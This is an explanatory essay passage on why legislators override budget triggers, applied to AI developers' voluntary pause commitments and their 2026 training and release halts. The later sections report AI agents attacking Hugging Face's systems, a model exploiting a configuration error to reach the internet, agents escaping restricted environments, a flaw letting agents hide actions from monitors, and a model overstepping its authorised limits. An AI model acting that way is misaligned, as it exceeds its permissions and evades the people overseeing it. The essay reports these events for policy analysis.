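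Among observations without the rule, they then gave more weight to those that most resembled adopters. If *p* is the estimated probability of adoption, the weight is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A country without the rule counts for 0.25 if its estimated chance of adopting it was 20%, and for 4 if the chance was 80%. They used the weighted group to estimate what the adopters would have done without the rule.

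Against this comparison group, the rule improved budget balances by 1.5% of GDP on average. That is five times the raw gap, so correcting for selection made the effect larger here, although it made the effect weaker in the literature as a whole.

The rule's effect varied widely around the average. Among the worst budgets (the 5th percentile), the balance was 3.1% of GDP better with the rule. Among the best, it was 1.2% worse, though this effect was not statistically significant. The rule moved about 20% of the observations into a middle range, 86% of them from the high-deficit end.

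This "bunching" is looser than the word suggests. The range runs from a deficit of 4.3% of GDP to a surplus of 3.3%, so a government with a balanced budget counts as near the limit. Caselli and Wingender found that extreme budgets became rarer, not that governments clustered at a deficit of 2.9%.

They also estimated effects for individual countries, on the strong assumption that the rule left the ranking of countries by deficit unchanged. Italy had a deficit of 6.75% of GDP in 1996, more than twice the limit, and they estimated that it would have been 7.8% without the rule. For deficits above 10%, the estimated improvement was more than 4% of GDP. Governments just inside the limit also improved, by about 1%. Greece had the largest average improvement, more than 3% of GDP a year, but still had a debt crisis, so a rule can restrain a government without preventing one.

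One reason for caution is that the weights can only correct for differences that the researchers measured, and a government's determination to put its finances in order is hard to measure. Another is that many countries took on the limit when they joined the EU, so the data can't separate the effects of the two. Caselli and Wingender argue that membership would not have changed deficits much in other ways. That is plausible, but many of these governments also wanted to join the euro, which required them to bring their deficits down. The researchers controlled for euro adoption, but this may not capture governments' efforts to qualify.

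Actual fines did not cause these budgets to improve. Caselli and Wingender did not test other explanations, but they suggest that voters or lenders may judge a government differently depending on whether its deficit is above or below 3% of GDP. If so, the limit could still influence budgets as a published standard when finance ministers decline to enforce it.

### American rules and very few observations

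The US federal government has no comparison group, but it has had several budget regimes in succession. In *Federal Budget Rules*, Auerbach (2008) therefore compared how Congress behaved under each one. He examined how much spending and tax laws responded to the previous surplus and the state of the economy, and whether that response changed when the rules did.

Auerbach argues that a fiscal limit can have an effect even if a simple majority can repeal it, because it can change how legislators bargain. Each legislator may want a low deficit and also want money for a favourite programme. Without a limit, holding back is pointless because everyone else will keep asking for money. With a limit, extra money for one programme has to come from another, so the requests partly offset each other and the majority gets the lower deficit it wanted.

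Some of the results fit the rules well. Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, each extra dollar of surplus was followed by about 16 cents more non-defence discretionary spending the next year, which makes sense if the only limit is on the deficit. The response vanished under the spending caps of the 1990s and returned at about 7 cents after 1998, once Congress had begun to ignore the caps. But there was also no response between 1975 and 1985, when there was no numerical limit.

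Auerbach also measured how much new laws raised or lowered the deficit in each half-year. The table combines his figures for taxes and non-interest spending into a net effect. The last column shows what that effect would have been if the budget and the economy had stayed in their average condition.

| Period | Change in deficit from new laws, each half-year | At average conditions |
|---|---|---|
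| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, 1986–1990 | −0.14% of GDP | −0.06% |
| Caps and PAYGO, 1991–1999 | −0.01% | −0.01% |
| After the rules eroded, 1999–2007 | +0.33% | +0.07% |

Congress cut deficits under the first rule and raised them once the rules had eroded. But the difference between the two periods falls from 0.46 to 0.13 points when budget and economic conditions are held constant, so most of it reflects the large surpluses and the economy of the later years. Auerbach calls his conclusions about the deficit "highly tentative".

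He is more confident that the rules changed the form of laws. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings tested a single year, so Congress concentrated its savings in that year. One estimate he cites attributes half of the period's deficit reduction to one-time measures such as asset sales. In 2003, when Republican leaders limited a tax cut to $350 billion over ten years, Congress passed a larger cut that was set to expire about halfway through.

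Auerbach's work also makes it harder to judge a rule by how long it lasted. He suggests that the caps and PAYGO survived for most of the 1990s partly because there were no new recessions and deficits were smaller, so Congress had little reason to break them. But Congress may also have spent less from 1991 to 1998 because of limits it later abandoned, and a record of overrides would not show that effect.

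Lutz and Follette (2012), in *Fiscal Rules, What Does the American Experience Tell Us?*, found no evidence that the same federal rules had influenced budget outcomes. They thought there were too few years for statistics, so they relied on a narrative history. Auerbach's estimate of how spending responded under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings uses only four annual observations, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to. With one national government and a handful of years under each rule, a modest effect would be very hard to detect or rule out.

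## Why do legislators override a trigger they voted for?

Lawmakers usually gain something as soon as they vote for a trigger, such as a higher debt limit or a claim to future savings, but the cuts come later. When they fall due, lawmakers weigh the harm the cuts would do against the difficulty of stopping them. Most explanations of overrides focus on one of these two factors.

### The price of breaking a commitment

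Economists worked out this comparison for central banks. Some scholars in effect assume that overruling a central bank is politically impossible, and others that it does a government no political harm. Lohmann, a political scientist, takes a middle position, because governments interfere with some institutions and not others, and only some of the time. Some breaches damage an institution's credibility, while nobody cares enough about others to object.

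In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss the banker at a cost. In ordinary times the government accepts the banker's decisions. After an extreme shock, a strict policy would harm the government more than dismissing the banker would, so the banker relaxes the policy before the government acts.

Suppose each override of a budget trigger does lawmakers 10 units of political harm, counting bad publicity, lost time and concessions to opponents. They face three cuts, which would do them 2, 5 and 20 units of harm. They accept the first two and override only the third. If putting the override in a must-pass bill lowers its harm to 1 unit, they override all three, although the cuts are no more harmful to them than before.

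| Loss from the cut | Override costs 10 | Override costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cut goes ahead | Override |
| 5 | Cut goes ahead | Override |
| 20 | Override | Override |

The 2010 pay-as-you-go rule seems to fit the last column, because Congress has erased both small and very large balances in must-pass bills. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings sequesters seem to fit the middle column better, since Congress kept the $11.7 billion cut of 1986 but cancelled the $83 billion cut of 1990. The 2% Medicare cut has lasted partly because Congress has already used its future savings to pay for other laws, which makes an override more expensive.

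The size of the cuts alone does not explain overrides, because Congress removed most of a $16.1 billion sequester in 1989 and let an $80.5 billion one stand in 2013. The model can fit both cases if an override was harder in 2013, when the parties could not agree on a substitute. But if the difficulty is inferred from the outcome, the model can explain any outcome. It is more useful when the difficulty is visible beforehand. In March 2025, for example, the German parties that wanted to loosen the debt brake needed a two-thirds majority, and they agreed to put €100 billion toward climate projects to win the Greens' support.

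Like Lohmann's central banker, a budget official who expects to be overruled may have a reason to give way first. This could partly explain why the European Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal in 2016, although the Commission gave economic reasons.

Governments could increase the penalty for overriding a trigger, but they would have to keep commitments they badly wanted to break. In the example, raising the penalty from 10 to 30 would force lawmakers to accept the loss of 20. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) identify the penalty for breaking a promise as a key reason policymakers avoid strong exchange rate commitments. Legislators may be wary of strong budget triggers for a similar reason.

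### How much freedom a spending limit should leave

An unbreakable rule would not necessarily be better. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models someone who will be tempted to spend too much but will also learn something useful before spending. Its main example is a person saving money, and it applies the same model to a government.

Some economists who model fiscal rules assume that the need for public spending varies, that only the government observes it, and that the government wants to spend more than citizens do at every level of need. Citizens could write a spending plan for each case if they could verify the need, or leave the decision to the government if it shared their preferences. Under these assumptions, neither solution works.

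Amador and colleagues found that the best rule always limits spending when need is high. A simple cap is the best rule overall if the likelihood of a given level of need does not fall too quickly as need rises towards the level at which the cap binds.

To see where the cap should go, call the level of need θ and the government's bias β, a number below 1. The government behaves as an unbiased one would if need were θ ÷ β. With β = 0.8, it behaves as if every need were 25% greater than it is. Let θ* be the need at which the cap starts to bind. The best cap satisfies:

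θ* ÷ β = the average of θ in all cases where θ is at least θ*

If every need between 0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely, then θ* = 1, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, which is also the average of the needs between 1 and 1.5. The government spends as it likes when need is below 1. When need is above 1, the cap limits it to what citizens would want at a need of 1.25.

This cap still lets the government spend more than citizens want when need is 1.1, and it blocks some spending they would approve when need is 1.5. So legislators can be right that a cap is too tight this year even if it is the best cap available. Their complaint justifies breaking the cap only if they would not say the same in milder years, and citizens cannot check that.

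Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrects two of the original paper's results. It shows that the best rule can include "money-burning", a penalty that destroys resources, even when need is at its highest. A sequester's crudeness is therefore not enough to show that it was badly designed.

### Penalties that lawmakers must impose on themselves

In the 2006 model, the government cannot exceed the cap. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) drops that assumption. The government can borrow any amount, and society can only penalise it afterwards. The penalty is limited in size and hurts society as well as the government.

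Some penalties for breaking a fiscal rule are informal. Halac and Yared cite a finding that EU countries that breach their limits pay interest rates 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher than compliant countries do. On €100 billion of new borrowing, that would cost €0.5 billion to €1.5 billion a year, though lenders may be reacting to weak finances rather than to the breach itself. A breach can also set a precedent. After Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, the next administration continued to ignore it.

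A government that undervalues the future also undervalues future penalties. With β = 0.8, a later penalty of 10 counts as only 8, before any ordinary discounting. The government breaks the limit if the gain exceeds this reduced penalty, which corresponds to the override cost in Lohmann's model.

Halac and Yared found that the best rule uses either no penalty or the largest one available. Smaller penalties still hurt society but discourage overspending in fewer cases. Under an assumption about how likely different spending needs are, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest penalty for any breach.

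If the largest penalty is severe enough, the government always obeys the limit. Otherwise, society can either loosen the limit until the government would respect it even in the worst year, or keep a tighter limit that restrains the government in most years and accept that it will break the limit and incur the penalty in extreme ones. The second option is better only when penalties are weak and extreme years are rare. In that case, Halac and Yared write, a breach "need not represent a failure".

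These results assume that society can commit to carrying out the penalty. That is doubtful when the people who must impose the penalty would also suffer from it. A sequester hurts the constituents of the members who can cancel it, and EU finance ministers vote on fines that their own countries might face next. The judges on Germany's Constitutional Court did not have this conflict in 2023 because they had no budget at stake.

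In an earlier version of the paper, Halac and Yared considered rules with no outside enforcer. The penalty for a breach is a period of overspending by later governments, and the prospect of this discourages the first breach. Chile's experience after 2009 resembles this, except that nothing guarantees the overspending will end.

The EU's decision in 2024 to reduce its fines can be compatible with the argument for the largest penalty, because a fine that ministers refuse to impose deters nobody. The smaller fine is the larger penalty in practice if ministers would impose it, but they have not yet imposed either the old fine or the new one.

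Halac and Yared also conclude that governments should tighten their limits when enforcement improves. In 1987, however, Congress strengthened the trigger and loosened the deficit targets in the same law. The original targets may have been so tight that even a stronger trigger could not have enforced them.

### Immediate losses and distant benefits

Much of the pressure for an override comes from the people a cut would hurt. Both models leave this out because they treat the government as a single decision-maker that wants to spend too much. Suppose a $300 million cut costs 3,000 people $100,000 each and saves 300 million taxpayers $1 each. The 3,000 know exactly what they will lose and when. The taxpayers probably won't notice a dollar, and they may only receive it years later, as slightly lower interest on the national debt.

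This explains why Congress relieved air travellers within a week in 2013 and why Swedish politicians cut pensioners' taxes when their pensions fell. It also fits the overrides of Medicare's cuts to doctors' fees.

But concentrated losses do not always lead to an override. The households that went without rental aid in 2013 lost far more than delayed passengers did, and got no relief. Many would have been waiting for help that never came, so they could not easily tell that the sequester was responsible, whereas delayed passengers could read the reason in the newspaper. To win an override, the victims of a cut seem to need a visible cause and some political weight as well as a large loss. The Medicare cut that began the same year falls on well-organised hospitals and doctors, but it takes only 2% of each payment, and patients see little difference.

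The same imbalance makes triggers easy to adopt, because nobody is losing anything yet and legislators can claim the savings at once, as they did when they extended the mandatory sequester. A vote for a trigger is therefore weak evidence that a legislator wanted the cuts, and a later override need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

### A threat that each side expects the other to fear

Some legislators vote for a trigger because they do not expect it to go off. Phil Gramm described his law as a threat to force a compromise, and Congress designed the 2011 trigger for the same purpose. Such a threat fails if each party thinks the other will give way first.

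In an invented example, two parties must each decide whether to give way. If both do, they split the losses from a deal and lose 3 each. If only one does, it loses 6 and the other loses nothing. If neither does, the sequester takes effect and each loses 10. Let *p* be the probability that one party assigns to the other giving way.

- Expected loss from giving way: 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*)
- Expected loss from holding out: 10(1 − *p*)

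Holding out looks better once *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If both parties are that confident, both hold out and lose 10 each, whereas with a deal they would have lost 3 each.

A harsher sequester makes a deal more likely. If each party would lose 25 under it, holding out makes sense only if *p* is above about 86%. This fits what happened in 1990, when agencies faced cuts of about a third and leaders reached a large agreement, and in 2011, when the threatened cuts were bearable and the committee failed.

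A sequester is a weaker threat when the parties expect Congress to override it. If both parties see a 50% chance that Congress will cancel the sequester, the expected loss from holding out falls from 10(1 − *p*) to 5(1 − *p*). That is less than the loss from giving way for every value of *p*, so neither party has a reason to compromise. Cancelling one sequester may therefore weaken the threat of the next, even when the cancellation was sensible.

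### How winning office changes a party's view

The people who set a trigger can often lift it, but their position may have changed by then. Halac and Yared mention political turnover as one source of the bias towards spending, because politicians value public money more when they decide how to use it.

Germany's Christian Democrats sued over extra borrowing while in opposition, then negotiated far more of it for defence and infrastructure after winning an election. Mariano Rajoy's party in Spain likewise gave up its own pension formula when it needed another party's votes.

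The German example has another possible explanation. Between the lawsuit and the amendment, European governments became less sure of American military protection, and defence needs grew. That alone could have changed the Christian Democrats' position, although it does not explain the infrastructure money.

### Telling a justified override from a failure of will

Overriding a trigger is sometimes the right decision. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, for example, could require cuts in a recession, which would have weakened the economy further. Halac and Yared pointed out in earlier work that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every possible shock.

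Any government can claim to face an exceptional need. Amador and colleagues offer one theoretical test of whether citizens would want that much spending even in the worst possible year. In the example with needs from 0.5 to 1.5, an uncapped government would fail this test whenever need was above 1.2, because it would then spend more than citizens would want at 1.5. Applying the test requires a view of how much spending the worst year would justify, and the government will usually have its own view.

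It is easier to look at what happened before the override and what lawmakers did afterwards. An override is more defensible if circumstances outside their control changed after they adopted the rule and they made up the lost savings in another way.

| Override | What had changed | Did lawmakers make up the saving? |
|---|---|---|
| US sequester cancelled, 1990 | Weaker economy, cost of rescuing savings and loan associations | Yes, with about $500bn of deficit reduction over five years |
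| France and Germany spared, 2003 | Weaker growth than expected | They promised to, and both deficits were below 3% by 2007 |
| Swiss repayment deadline extended | Large pandemic debt | Full repayment still due, by 2035 or 2039 |
| German transfer of €60bn to a climate fund, 2022 | Nothing that made climate spending a pandemic need | No, and the court cancelled the transfer |
| US PAYGO balances erased, 2025 | Congress's own tax law | No |

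The 1990 override is the easiest to defend, since Congress replaced an unworkable cut with a much larger saving. The 2025 override is the hardest to defend, because the July tax law accounted for most of the balance that legislators erased in November, and they had known the law's cost when they passed it. The 2003 decision falls in between, because the Commission also accepted that both countries needed more time, but ministers refused to put them under formal notice.

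The difficulty of an override also helps to show whether lawmakers had a serious reason for it. If they override a cut even though doing so is hard for them politically, the public can infer that the cut would have been worse for them. The public learns almost nothing from an easy override. A separate recorded vote makes overriding harder, and so does a duty to repay. Halac and Yared give the Swiss debt brake as an example of a rule with an escape clause that leads to costly measures later. A Swiss government that uses the clause without a real need must still find the money afterwards.

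This method has a serious weakness, because it measures the loss to lawmakers, not to the country. Requiring lawmakers to give up a lot for an override would block the overrides they care little about, including some that poor households badly need. In 2013, that requirement might have stopped any relief for families without rental aid while still letting the air traffic bill through.

A series of overrides should be judged differently from a single one. Each law that postponed Medicare's fee cuts was reasonable on its own, but Congress kept passing them long after it was clear that the formula did not work, partly because repealing the formula would have meant admitting the full cost.

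## What precommitted AI halts exist, and what has happened when they came due?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that require them to hold back a dangerous AI model until they have safeguards for it. Each company writes its own rule, judges whether a model has met the condition, and can amend the rule afterwards, whereas with budget triggers one office usually certifies a breach and a separate legislature can override the result. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, which it had never had to act on. Between July and November 2026 both companies stopped some training or releases, mostly because managers decided to. A written threshold clearly played a part only in OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra.

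### The if-then commitment

A developer that makes an if-then commitment promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model's release or further training until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice would give a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them, because a thief could undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.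 A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor store it. He thinks this would probably mean pausing development as soon as there were warning signs.

This commitment has the same five parts as a budget trigger, but dangerous ability is much harder to measure than a deficit. To test the weapons threshold directly, researchers would have to give novices the model and a laboratory and see how many produced a weapon. They can run safer versions with a less dangerous pathogen, but these are slow and expensive, so most tests are sets of chemistry and biology questions, which are much easier than making a weapon. A model that fails them is probably not close to the threshold, but one that passes may not be close either. Some companies therefore add a buffer, so their duties begin when tests suggest a model is getting close.

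Karnofsky also presents the commitment as a compromise. People who expect dangerous models soon can expect it to produce safeguards soon, and people who doubt the danger can expect it to require little beyond some testing. Much like a budget trigger, it is easy to adopt because some of those who agree to it do not expect it to constrain them.

### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, scored models for dangerous ability after taking safeguards into account. As Karnofsky read it, a "high" score stopped release and a "critical" score stopped further development. Under the *Preparedness Framework* that replaced it in April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model at the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.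 OpenAI can therefore keep training a Critical model if it judges the safeguards good enough. The change is smaller than it looks, because good safeguards could also have lowered a model's score under the old framework.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as stricter about what counted as sufficient. But a press report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), noted that OpenAI could now relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach that May.

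Anthropic's rule depends even more on competitors. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
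- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

If a competitor adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

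The 2024 framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave the company a different way to avoid a halt. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", so it could choose the protocols and continue.

The clauses about competitors are escape clauses. Budget escape clauses usually cover rare events, but AI companies almost always have competitors close behind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. With a gap that small, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else would soon catch up, so the first of its two commitments may almost never apply.

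### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), which were stricter for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central sentence, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

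Anthropic loosened some of the details, however, and lists the changes on a public page (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also gave up a fixed safety margin because its testers could not say with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below.

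The change of 14 May 2025 is the closest to a fiscal override. Anthropic was about to need its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, and activated them that same month. Their security requirements, which protect model weights against theft, already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it in the month it had to comply, much as Congress raised its spending caps in 2000 to fit the bills it still had to pass.

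Anthropic met its main ASL-3 duty. It built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it later described the cost as reasonable. No halt came due because Anthropic had the new safeguards the rule required ready.

The next threshold concerned AI research, and it was harder to tell when a model had reached it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

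### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change partly by how hard the company's thresholds had been to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result persuaded few people.

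Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and requirements that no company could meet alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it seemed likely enough to prepare for.

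*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Many people had relied on that reading. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself to the mast, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

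Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it had learned how poorly the tests worked. It also announced the change before it reached the higher levels, rather than redefining those levels to make compliance easy, an option it said it had considered. The critics still have a strong point, because the promise was only useful if it applied when competitors did not pause. As with the repeal of the Medicare advisory board, nothing had yet come due, though Anthropic could see the next threshold approaching.

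In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced a roadmap of public safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside review in some cases. It calls the goals "nonbinding". It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its weapons classifiers. The board can still change the policy if the chief executive and the officer who runs the policy propose it, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the policy. Anthropic must publish each change by the day it takes effect.

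Anthropic has also adjusted the threshold for a "highly capable" model, which decides when the remaining commitments apply. In April 2026, one way to cross it was for AI to double the pace of AI progress relative to what it would have been without AI. That wording could be read to cover a case where progress would otherwise have fallen to half its usual pace and AI restored it to normal. In July Anthropic ruled this case out, reasoning that overall progress might continue at a steady pace instead of accelerating.

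### OpenAI's Critical threshold, August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code and then reviewed each project before letting it resume.

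Astra, a newer model, had no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

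This is the clearest case of a precommitted AI halt coming due. OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, its framework required safeguards during development, and it acted while it was still in doubt. But the rule did not require OpenAI to stop developing Astra, and it continued the work that it judged to meet the new controls.

OpenAI then went further than its rule required. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

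OpenAI gave no dollar figure but wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it watched. It also included a small trigger. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unlike the thresholds, this rule makes a halt the default when the evidence is unclear.

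Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Congress similarly rewrote Gramm-Rudman-Hollings in 1987 as a large sequester came due. But Congress relaxed its targets, whereas OpenAI tightened its controls in the meantime and said its new approach would extend beyond the current framework.

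OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The threshold therefore delayed the release and restricted what most customers could do with the model, but customers still got it within a month of the first warning.

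### Eleven days in September

On 20 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI says it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

OpenAI used the pause to have its AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments the company then built for training. The company also strengthened its monitoring and shutdown systems.

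No outside body had to approve the restart. In a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

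During the pause, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The High and Critical thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a model can overstep its instructions without crossing either one.

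### Anthropic delays its next model

That summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

Anthropic announced its largest delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Amodei said the company had moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. This gave it at least six more weeks to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. He said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional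 employees to safety work and had already fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half the lead.

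Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. At a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, that would be roughly $90 billion. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause, however, because unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

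Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. No written rule required it, since Anthropic presented it as a voluntary step and did not claim that its commitments about competitors applied. Since April, the policy had explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thought fit. The delay is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February argument that one company's pause might make the world less safe. Amodei still maintained that pausing AI development entirely would be unrealistic and undesirable, so he may have thought six weeks too short for less careful developers to take the lead.

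Anthropic faced criticism before the announcement. Days before its stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

### How long each stop lasted and who decided it

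| Stop in 2026 | Length | Cost the company described | Written rule or managers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: advanced models running code or using online tools in research | Some work resumed quickly, some took weeks | Part of "great cost and delays" | Choice, after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, 7 August: Astra work below the new security standard | Much of it still stopped on 18 August | Part of the same | Critical threshold required safeguards; managers chose what to stop |
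| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks | Part of the same | Choice |
| OpenAI, August: largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Part of the same | Choice |
| Anthropic, August: external cyber evaluations and riskier training | Several weeks for the training | None given | Apparently choice |
| OpenAI, 20 September: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | None given | Choice, after a model reached the internet |
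| OpenAI, September: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported | Loss of the October release | Apparently choice, after internal tests |
| Anthropic, November: pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | "Costly delays" | Choice, as a precaution |

The companies wrote most of the accounts behind this table, and none of those accounts gives a cost in dollars. All the stops with a known end were short, and managers could end each one when they were satisfied. Even so, both companies paused expensive work though no rule forced them to, which is not what the history of budget triggers would lead us to expect. The Hugging Face attack probably explains much of this, since the danger was no longer hypothetical and the whole industry was under scrutiny.

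### What the law requires

Several governments now regulate the most advanced AI models, mainly through disclosure. Anthropic cites laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, all of which push developers to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. None automatically halts training or release when a model crosses a set threshold. California's law also requires large developers to follow their published plans, but developers may revise the plans if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI address these laws in documents separate from their voluntary policies, so the law does not necessarily enforce promises made in those policies.

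Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but officials have to decide to. In the United States, Anthropic and several competitors signed an agreement with President Donald Trump in September 2026 to police themselves.

Amodei now wants a law that would let regulators block the release, internal use or training of models whose risks they judged unacceptable. Such a block would also depend on an official's decision. His proposed waiting period would work more like an automatic trigger. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, whatever anyone thought of the risk. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version.

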